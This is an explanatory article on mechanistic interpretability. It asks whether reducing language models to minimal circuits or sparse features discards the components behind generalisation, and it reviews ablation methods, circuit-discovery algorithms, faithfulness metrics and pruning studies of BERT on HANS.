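# Does reducing a neural network to a minimal circuit or sparse features remove what helps it generalise?

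## What is removed, and what generalisation means here

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. A modern network has too many parts to describe them all, so researchers usually reduce it first. They choose a behaviour, collect inputs that show it, and look for the few parts that reproduce the behaviour on those inputs. They leave the rest out of the explanation. Engineers do something similar when they compress networks to reduce the computation needed to run them. In both cases, the omitted parts may have helped the network on inputs that nobody tried, and a description without them may not describe how the network handles such inputs.

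### Components, circuits and sparse features

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, joined by connections whose numerical weights come from training. The numbers the neurons produce on a particular input are the network's activations. A component is any part that someone can remove separately, such as a weight, a neuron, a layer or a connection. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have components called attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found three that copy names. When they simulated one of these heads attending to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than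 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

A circuit is a subset of components, with their connections, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. Given the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Their circuit for this behaviour has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The more neutral term "subnetwork" covers whatever remains after someone removes components, whether or not anyone has interpreted it.

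A sparse feature is a pattern of activation spread over many neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted such features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic. One of them, by Anthropic's account, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. If x is the original activation, then

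x = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ + ε

where each w is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of that feature on the present input (nearly all of them zero), b is a constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce. "Sparsity" therefore has two senses in this literature: the fraction of components removed, or how few features are active at once.

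### Switching a component off

Researchers test what a component contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative while leaving the rest of the network running. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

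They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences came from the same templates but had three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer. The average keeps what is constant across those sentences (that a head outputs a name at this point) and removes what varies (which name). Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another particular input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example of a prompt about John and Mary whose replacement activations come from a prompt about Gary, Nora and Naomi.

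Miller and colleagues found that small changes in the ablation method can change a circuit's scores considerably, and concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. Some findings are less sensitive to the method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model that learns "off-by-one" addition from examples. Ablating the identified heads made the model revert to ordinary addition every time, whether the study used zero ablation, mean ablation or replacement with the heads' outputs on a matched prompt.

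Mean ablation also complicates claims about generalisation, because an ablated component still outputs a fixed value that suits the reference sentences. A circuit that does well under mean ablation does so with the help of these values, which may be useless or harmful on other kinds of text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, average over the network's whole training distribution, which leaves much less information about any one task in the fixed values, but they do not regard mean ablation as a perfect measure.

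### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, and later studies such as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) still apply them. M is the full network and C is the circuit. F(C) is the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences, with everything outside C ablated.

A circuit C is faithful to the full network M if their performance scores, F(C) and F(M), are close, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For GPT-2 small, F(M) was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full network's performance.

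A faithful circuit can still be a bad explanation. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Each is perfectly faithful, but an account that mentions only one wrongly implies that damaging it would end the behaviour. GPT-2 small has roughly this kind of redundancy, with heads that take over the copying when the usual ones are off. Completeness rules out such accounts by requiring the circuit and the network to behave alike under the same damage. For every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K means C without K. A circuit this size has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit is incomplete by its discoverers' own test.

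A circuit C is minimal if every component contributes to its performance. For each component v, there should be some set K, drawn from the rest of the circuit, such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The definition includes K because when two components do the same job, removing one makes no difference until the other is removed too. Both therefore count as necessary. Much later work uses "minimal" to mean the smallest subnetwork that reaches a target score. Gao and colleagues, for example, look for the smallest circuit that achieves a set loss on a task. This criterion keeps only one of the two components. Whether a "minimal" circuit contains the network's redundancy (several components that carry the same information or can do the same job) thus depends on the definition of minimality.

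The definition of completeness has also changed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) rescales the scores so that the intact network gets 1 and the fully ablated one gets 0. A perfect circuit then has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, where completeness 0 means that the network without the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network. This is Wang and colleagues' condition applied only when K is the whole of C, so it is much weaker. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses the terms sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone, and necessary if removing it does more damage than removing a random set of the same size and make-up.

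All these scores are averages over a chosen set of inputs. Wang and colleagues' numbers come from fifteen sentence templates, and a circuit could pass all three of their tests on those templates but still leave out components that the network needs for other inputs.

### Five operations that go by similar names

Papers on circuits, pruning and sparsity describe at least five operations on a network, and only some of them change the network that users interact with.

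- Masking components for analysis. The weights stay as they are, and researchers only decide which components to switch off during a test. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn a number between 0 and 1 for every connection and round it at the end to "keep" or "drop". In CodeLlama-13B, a model for programming, 0.04% of the connections matched the full model on evaluating Boolean expressions. Despite the word "pruning", the deployed network does not change.
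- Pruning without retraining. An engineer deletes components for good and runs what is left, with the surviving weights untouched. The deployed network changes, and loses whatever the deleted parts did that no survivor also does.
- Pruning with retraining. After the deletion, training continues, so the deployed network loses parts and its remaining weights move too. Good accuracy afterwards proves that a smaller network can do the job. It does not prove that the deleted parts were idle in the original, because the survivors may have learned to replace them.
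- Replacing activations by sparse features. Researchers run the network with an SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations at some layer. Every component is still present; the loss is the reconstruction error. The deployed network changes only if its operator leaves the substitute in place.
- Training a network to be sparse. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero at every step of training, until in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. The result is a new network, and deploying it would mean deploying something other than the familiar dense model. They estimate the cost at 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model of similar ability.

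One paper can combine several of these. Gao and colleagues train sparse models, then mask them to isolate circuits. One of these circuits closes a string of program text with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. Both the sparse training and the masking contribute to its small size.

As researchers ordinarily use them, masking and feature replacement leave the deployed network unchanged, so they cannot make it generalise worse. If the reduced version fails on new inputs, the flaw is in the explanation. Pruning, by contrast, can damage the deployed network itself.

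### Three meanings of "generalise"

In the most common sense, a network generalises if its average accuracy holds up on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as those used in training or circuit discovery. According to Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, earlier circuit studies evaluated their methods on the same examples they had used to find the circuits. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues searched for circuits on 200 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind and tested them on 36,084 others, but all of these sentences came from the same thirty templates.

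Accuracy on rare or shifted inputs can differ from average accuracy. If one kind of input makes up a thousandth of the test set, a network that fails on all of it loses only a tenth of a percentage point on average, which few people would notice. Shifted inputs come from a systematically different source, often one that researchers build to defeat a shortcut. A standard example is HANS, which tests networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", but a network that relies on shared words will judge that it does, because both sentences contain the same words.

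"Generalise" also applies to explanations. A circuit or simplified model found on some inputs generalises if it still predicts the original network's outputs on others, whether or not those outputs are correct. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small transformers trained to match brackets. A version with heavily compressed attention made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but its predictions differed on new ones, where the original did well.

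A reduced network can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that forces each attention head to look at a single position, and it slightly outperformed the original on deeper nesting than the training data contained. Because it generalised better, it was an inaccurate description of the original. Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Since their circuit works by detecting a repeated name, they guessed that repeating the other name as well would confuse GPT-2 small, and doing so raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. Their explanation generalised fairly well to sentences that the network itself handled badly, though they admit that they do not fully understand what happens inside the network on those sentences.

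Researchers disagree about how far circuits usually carry over to other inputs. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted separate circuits for variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, then tested each circuit on the other variants. Both circuits stayed faithful on the other's inputs in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The faithfulness of a circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes and their contents fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues for a more hopeful reading, in which circuits with different parts can be versions of a single mechanism.

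### Two views of the discarded parts

Suppose someone removes more and more of a network while its accuracy on familiar inputs stays roughly level. People who work on these methods have opposite expectations about how the network will perform on unfamiliar inputs.

On one view, reducing a network to a minimal circuit lowers its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The procedure discards a component if removing it makes no difference on the discovery set, the inputs chosen for the search, but the component may still matter on other inputs. It may look redundant because another component does the same job, because the discovery set lacks the inputs that require it, or because it corrects a shortcut that works on familiar inputs. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tracked the effective size of BERT, an older language model, during training. They defined effective size as the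 size of the smallest subnetwork that comes within three percentage points of the full network's accuracy on a given set of inputs. It stayed flat on familiar inputs, but on HANS, which tests generalisation, it rose steeply just as the model began to answer correctly. The ability to generalise therefore seems to have come from additional components that a search on familiar inputs would discard.

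The opposing view is that accuracy on unfamiliar inputs holds or improves. An overparameterised network, one with more than enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, has room for noise, memorised examples, and spurious cues that merely coincide with the right answer in the data. On this view, removing these leaves the general rule. The main evidence is "grokking", in which a small network fits its training examples early and only much later, suddenly, begins to solve new ones. On a common account, a sparse subnetwork that has the rule replaces a dense one that had memorised the examples, and the network's effective size falls. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to circuit discovery. Its method repeats the search on many random subsamples of the discovery set and keeps only the components that are selected consistently. In an image classifier,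 the circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and lost one that responds to birds. On shifted images, the filtered circuits were smaller than unfiltered ones and up to 56% more accurate, though the paper made this comparison between circuits, not with the full network.

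## How circuit discovery decides what to discard

Researchers first found circuits by hand, switching off one group of components after another until a small set remained. Programs now do most of this work. The researcher supplies a discovery set of prompts and a "corrupted" version of each prompt with a crucial detail changed. The program then removes connections between components, called edges, by resample ablation, which replaces an edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt.

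The program also needs a measure of how far the circuit's output has moved from the full network's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the probability that the full network gives to the next word y, and Q(y) is the circuit's, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible words. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the full network is certain of one word, a divergence of 2 nats means that the circuit gives that word a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

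### Removing one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the manual procedure into an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network, G, as its working circuit, H. Beginning at the output and moving back towards the input, it tries removing each connection in turn. The removal becomes permanent if

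D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is now the mean divergence over the discovery set and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise the connection goes back in.

For the Mary-and-John behaviour, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single sentence template. With τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine of GPT-2 small's attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. On another task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which had been found in earlier manual work.

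ACDC is less good at finding everything the network uses. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right name. ACDC recovered these only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, and the resulting circuit of 443 connections also contained heads that the manual study had not reported. When they replaced the KL divergence with the margin between the right name's score and the wrong one's, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold. On that metric, removing a head that lowers the right name's score counts as an improvement. A program that maximises performance will therefore discard parts that the network uses, and the circuit may do the task better than the network.

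The threshold limits the harm from each removal, but many small losses can add up. Conmy and colleagues also studied a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python function documentation. The full model scored the right name above the wrong ones by an average margin of 0.48. At a threshold of 0.005, ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 connections and the margin was 0.58. At 0.095 it kept 34 and the margin fell to −1.7, meaning that a wrong name scored higher than the right one on average. The smaller circuit nevertheless closely resembled the one researchers had proposed by hand, which had a margin of −1.6.

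ACDC tests each connection in a network that is already missing the ones it removed earlier, so the order of the tests can affect the result, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. The method is also slow because it has to run the network again for every connection, and a model with 13 billion parameters has nearly four million connections even when each attention head counts as only a few units.

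### Scoring every connection at once

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of a removal instead of measuring it. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of the field, it needs only two forward passes through the network, one on the original prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass to compute gradients. The estimated effect of removing a connection is

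(a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

where a is the value the connection carries on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the corrupted prompt, and F is the metric. The gradient ∂F/∂a gives the rate at which the metric changes as the value starts to move, and the formula assumes that the rate stays the same all the way to a′.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses this estimate in a discovery method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every connection, ranks the connections by the absolute value of their scores, and keeps the top k. The researcher either chooses k or searches for the smallest k at which the circuit reaches a target score, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) does for a non-transformer language model. Because the ranking ignores the sign, a connection that hurts the right answer can rank as high as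 one that helps it.

EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric. Before any connections are removed, the circuit and the network are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so every connection would get the same score. Researchers have to use a task-specific metric instead, such as the margin between two names.

The straight-line assumption is a further weakness, because moving a connection's value slightly may have almost no effect while moving it all the way changes the answer. A variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") therefore measures the gradient at several points between the corrupted and original values and averages the results. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared different numbers of points on three tasks. Using one point is the same as EAP. Two points still gave an unfaithful circuit for the later-year task,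 but three or more gave faithful circuits on all three tasks. The paper settled on five, which makes the method five times slower than EAP. The averaged scores ranked connections well enough to select a faithful circuit, but they were still poor estimates of the effect of replacing the activations, so individual scores do not reliably measure how much each connection contributes.

Both versions also score each connection with all the others in place, so they can miss connections that have backups.

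### Learning which connections to keep

The third approach treats the choice of a circuit as an optimisation problem over all connections together. In its simplest form, the program looks for the circuit C that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D( G(xᵢ) ‖ C(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ) ) + λ|C|

where xᵢ is one of the n prompts in the discovery set, x̃ᵢ is its corrupted partner, |C| is the number of components kept, and λ is a penalty for each one. The first term is the mean divergence between the full network's output and the circuit's. A component stays in the circuit only if removing it would raise that mean by more than λ.

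There are too many subsets of components to try them all, so these methods learn a mask for each component, a number z between 0 and 1, and round it at the end. During the search, the component passes on z times its original value plus (1 − z) times its corrupted value, and gradient descent adjusts all the masks together. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective close to the one above, with an extra term that rewards right answers. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) sets a target sparsity instead of a fixed penalty. Training increases the penalty for keeping connections until the circuit is about as sparse as the target, so the size of the penalty depends on the target.

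Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, using thirty sentence templates and removing 96.6% of the connections each time.

| Method | Mean divergence (200 prompts) | Time | Mean divergence (100,000 prompts) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

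Assigning each of the two names a probability of one half would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this sparsity only Edge Pruning's circuit matched the model better than guessing. The methods' results were much closer when the task used one template instead of thirty. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time or straight-line estimates may be good enough for such simple tasks.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to a much larger model, Code Llama-13B, which has 3,872,820 connections at this level of detail. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt contained only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 connections (0.03%) reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt also contained three solved examples, a circuit of 1,464 connections (0.04%) reached 87.25%, compared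 with 89.25% for the full model.

Comparing accuracy makes the two circuits look closer to the full model than they were. They gave the same answer as the model on 90% and 91.25% of the test expressions. If every answer was either "True" or "False", then whenever circuit and model disagreed, one of them was right. On about 6.4% of the expressions, the instruction circuit must have been wrong and the model right, and on about 3.6% the reverse. These differences partly cancel in the accuracy figures, but in both cases the circuit fails to reproduce the model's answer. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit whose outputs always match the full model's can misrepresent how the model computes them.

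Haider and colleagues report a more extreme case from GPT-2 small. DiscoGP, a mask-learning method that also removes individual weights, produced a circuit that chose the right name 93% of the time. But the circuit's outputs diverged from the full model's by a mean of 6.7 nats, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning's circuit.

Learning a mask can produce a solution that the original network never used. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running older mask-learning and scoring methods on networks with scrambled weights, which have no real circuit to find. Some methods still improved their scores, especially when they replaced removed parts with zero, though all did much better on the trained network. Haider and colleagues use corrupted prompts partly for this reason. Activations from these prompts push the circuit toward the wrong answer, so a circuit that still gets the right one probably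 relies on the components that distinguish the two.

What gets discarded also depends on the size of the unit being removed. Because Edge Pruning treated each block of neurons between the attention layers as a single unit, its circuit for the Mary-and-John task kept every block. When Haider and colleagues put masks on individual neurons as well, their program dropped half of the blocks and nearly three quarters of the neurons in the blocks' first layers. Accuracy was about the same (95.8% compared with 95.2%), but the divergence from the full model rose from 0.17 to 0.47.

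### What happens to a component that matters only rarely

Suppose that a component matters on 1% of the inputs in the discovery set, and that removing it raises the loss by 2 nats on each of those and has no effect on the rest. The mean increase is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats. If the penalty is 0.03 per component, removing it improves the objective, so the program discards it. If half of the discovery set consisted of such inputs, the mean increase would be 0.5 × 2 = 1 nat, and the program would keep the component. The decision differs only because the mixture of inputs does, since the network and the component's effect on each input are the same in both cases.

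More generally, suppose removing a component adds d nats of error on a fraction p of the inputs, regardless of which other components are present. The program keeps the component only when p × d exceeds λ. Here d is 2 and λ is 0.03, so the program discards the component if it is needed on less than 1.5% of inputs, even though the right answer's probability on those inputs falls from near certainty to 14%. The program would keep a component whose removal adds 0.05 nats on every input, although removing it would lower the probability of a certain answer only to 95% and never change which answer the network gives.

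ACDC's threshold works in the same way. If 1% of inputs in a source are of the rare kind, a discovery set of 50 prompts drawn at random from it contains none of them about 60% of the time. Removing the component then has no measured effect, so any threshold above zero discards it. With one rare prompt in the set, the mean effect is 2/50 = 0.04, still below the threshold of 0.0575 that Conmy and colleagues used. The component survives only if the set contains at least two rare prompts, which happens about 9% of the time. In practice its chances are often worse, because researchers write prompts from a few templates to isolate one behaviour, and the rare kind may not fit any template. EAP keeps the k highest-scoring connections instead of applying a threshold to each component. When it averages scores over the discovery set, a rarely needed connection can rank below connections that matter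 a little on every prompt.

When a paper calls a component unnecessary, it therefore means unnecessary on that discovery set, by that metric, at that tolerance.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

The method of ablation also affects a circuit's score. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, and it scored 87%. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the word positions the circuit specifies. This test best fits the original hypothesis, and it raised the median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the correct answer with more confidence than the full model. Scores were lower when they replaced mean ablation with resample ablation or ablated at every word position. Scores also differed between sentences that gave the two names in different orders.

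A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing its margin by the full model's. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores. They also found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model's average behaviour but not its behaviour on many single sentences, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

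Even when a network's program is known, which connections belong to its circuit depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues showed this using Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program directly into a transformer's weights. Their example transformer computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation leaves it intact, so the connection looks unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resample ablation but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all their algorithms appeared to fail. Once Miller and colleagues adjusted the algorithms to work on connections and used the matching reference circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

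The formal criteria can also accept circuits with unnecessary components. In a post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers who sign as Niels and Iván constructed small counterexamples to Wang and colleagues' tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In one network, component A does the task perfectly, and two other components always output +1 and −1 on the task's inputs. The network adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel. With zero ablation, the whole network passes all three tests, but so does A alone. Each constant component looks essential because removing it by itself ruins the output, although removing both does no harm. If the researcher treats the pair as a single component, the whole network fails the minimality test.

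In their example, the circuit of A and +1 is incomplete, and removing +1 makes it complete. The completeness test does not directly check whether adding a component would help. The example also bears on generalisation, because the two constants cancel on the inputs for this task but might not on others. If they don't, A alone and the whole network would give different answers, even though both passed every test on the original inputs.

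### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

All of these methods check a circuit on a finite list of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full network on every input within a region. They choose some starting inputs xⱼ and draw a small region of radius ε around each one. A circuit is "input-robust" if, for every input z in these regions,

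‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where C(z) and G(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the network, δ is the tolerance, and the removed components have fixed values. To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in a region produces a forbidden output. Here the forbidden output is a difference greater than δ.

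They define a similar property for ablation. A circuit is "patching-robust" if its output on each starting input stays within the tolerance when the removed components are set to any values that some input in the region could produce. This partly answers Miller and colleagues' objection, because the result no longer depends on one arbitrary choice of replacement.

The program uses a greedy search. It tries to remove each component and makes the removal permanent only if the verifier can still prove the property. A greedy search can stop at a circuit from which no single component can be removed, although two could be removed together because their effects cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed if it requires both kinds of robustness, the region for replacement values includes the region for inputs, and any mixture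 of activations from that region also counts as possible. Under these conditions, adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. A different set of components might still form a smaller circuit.

The experiments used small image classifiers, with single neurons or image filters as components. Hadad and colleagues ran the greedy search once with sampled inputs and once with proofs, then checked whether each circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout its regions. Among the circuits found by sampling, 46.5% passed on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 27.6% on traffic signs, 19.2% on handwritten digits and 9.5% on the TaxiNet image dataset. All the circuits found with proofs passed, because that search rejected every removal it could not certify. They were slightly larger on average, with 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10 and 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 on digits.

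The sampled search had therefore discarded components that mattered on inputs almost identical to those it had used. But the test is strict, because a circuit fails if its output differs too much at even one point in the region, even if such points are very rare and the predicted class stays the same. The low pass rates therefore do not imply that the circuits were inaccurate on average.

A proof of this kind changes how the program treats rare inputs. In the earlier example, the program discarded a component because removing it had little effect on average across all inputs. If even one of the starting inputs is of the rare kind, the proof must hold there too, so the program keeps the component if removing it has an effect above the tolerance on that input. But if none of the regions contains such an input, the program can still discard the component. The regions are small, with sizes taken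 from a competition for verifiers, and cover slight changes to particular images. A photograph of a new object, or one from a different source, will normally lie outside all of them.

The proof also does not establish that the network's outputs are correct. If the network misclassifies an image in the region, a certified circuit must reproduce that output to within the tolerance. The proof does not test interpretations of what the remaining components do. *Certified Circuits* gives a different guarantee, which concerns whether the selected components stay the same when the discovery set changes.

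Computing time is the main practical limit. On CIFAR-10, finding an input-robust circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for the sampled search, and finding a patching-robust one took about 90 minutes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. For language models, researchers still have to test circuits on inputs outside the discovery set and see where they fail.

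## Subnetworks that match on familiar inputs and fail on new ones

For *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar and colleagues searched for subnetworks on one set of inputs, then tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. They used two versions of BERT, a network with about 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned (further trained) each on a different task. One learned MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence implies another. The other learned QQP, which involves judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

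A network can do well on both tasks by comparing words, because the right answer is usually "yes" when a pair shares most of its words. The HANS sentences break this pattern for MNLI, and a dataset called PAWS breaks it for QQP with pairs such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?" Bhaskar and colleagues focused on pairs whose right answer is "no", so a network that only compares words scores close to zero.

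They used the four kinds of HANS sentence that BERT handled best. Two rearrange the words, by swapping subject and object or by adding a prepositional phrase. In the other two, the second sentence is a clause of the first: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran", and "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply "The tourists shouted". BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off early in fine-tuning, and its accuracy on HANS began to rise much later. Its final HANS accuracy was 86.7% on swapped subjects and objects and 73.5% on prepositional phrases, but only about 33% on each of the clause types.

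### Twelve searches on the same network

Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned network and learned a mask for each of its 144 attention heads and each of its feed-forward layers, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. They fixed a target sparsity and used mean ablation. The search could have removed feed-forward layers, but it removed only heads. They ran it 12 times on the same network, changing only the random seed.

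At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks came within about three percentage points of BERT's 83.3% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the "if" sentences ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. They also failed on different kinds of sentences. One scored 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects and 18.0% on "if" sentences, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. MNLI accuracy alone would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

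The subnetwork that reached 50.2% did better on "if" sentences than BERT, which got 33.0%, but it lost most of BERT's ability on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. It is therefore an inaccurate explanation of how BERT handles either kind of sentence.

At 70% sparsity, nearly all the subnetworks failed on almost every HANS type, while their MNLI accuracy was still 74 to 76%, seven to nine points below the full network. An ordinary test would therefore have shown some damage, but much less than HANS did. Between these levels, accuracy on HANS fell fairly smoothly as sparsity rose, and no subnetwork sparser than 30% generalised as well as the full network on either task. The QQP results followed the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence because the full network scored only 14.8% on the PAWS pairs.

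RoBERTa, which is similar in design to BERT, gives a clearer case because the full network did well on all four HANS types. At 50% sparsity, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to between 84.1% and 85.8% on MNLI, but from 99.4% to between 46.0% and 87.0% on HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects.

GPT-2 small did not follow the pattern of sparser subnetworks generalising worse. The full model scored 47.4% on "if" sentences, the only difficult type on which it scored above 30%. Every subnetwork at 40% sparsity scored lower than that, but the average rose from 26.9% at 40% sparsity to 33.9% at 60%. On two types of sentence where the right answer is "yes", the averages fell over the same range, from 98.1% to 85.3% and from 92.0% to 79.9%. A general shift towards answering "no" would produce both changes. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned shortcuts for spotting contradictions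 as well as implications.

### The heads that every subnetwork kept

Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 MNLI subnetworks, including the 12 that partly generalised and the 12 that barely did. Twelve random subnetworks at 70% sparsity would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. The same nine heads also appeared when Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a checkpoint from just before the network began to generalise.

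Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, as a word-comparing shortcut requires. Some of the others attend to the previous or next word, and several in the higher layers attend to the marker between the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the "heuristic core". Eight heads played the same role in the QQP network, and five of them are also in the MNLI core, so BERT may have had heads for detecting repeated words before any fine-tuning.

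If these heads only carried out the shortcut, removing them from the full network should have made it more robust. Bhaskar and colleagues tried this and measured the following accuracies (in per cent).

| Removed from BERT | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
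| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three core heads together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing a single head from layer 4 lowered BERT's score by 0.4 points on MNLI and by more than 40 on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Removing it along with two other core heads lowered the score by 2.9 points on MNLI and 83.1 on the swapped sentences. BERT evidently needs to detect repeated words before it can detect that their order has changed. Heads outside the core use the core's output to correct the shortcut, so BERT can't make the correction if either group is removed. The 83.1-point loss is slightly more than the sum of the three heads' separate effects (75.8 points), which Bhaskar and colleagues take as further evidence that other heads depend on these three. On the "if" sentences, however, removing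 all three lowered the score by 12.9 points, less than the sum of their separate effects.

Removing one of the core heads, head 10 of layer 10, raised accuracy on both clause types by five to eight points but lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.8 points. Bhaskar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deleting the whole core would not make such a model robust.

A researcher who used the subnetwork at 70% sparsity to explain BERT would say that BERT judges implication by comparing words. This is a fair account of about three quarters of BERT's answers on MNLI, but it is wrong about how BERT handles swapped subjects and objects. Users would get answers based on this word-comparison shortcut only if an engineer deployed the subnetwork.

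### Effective size during training

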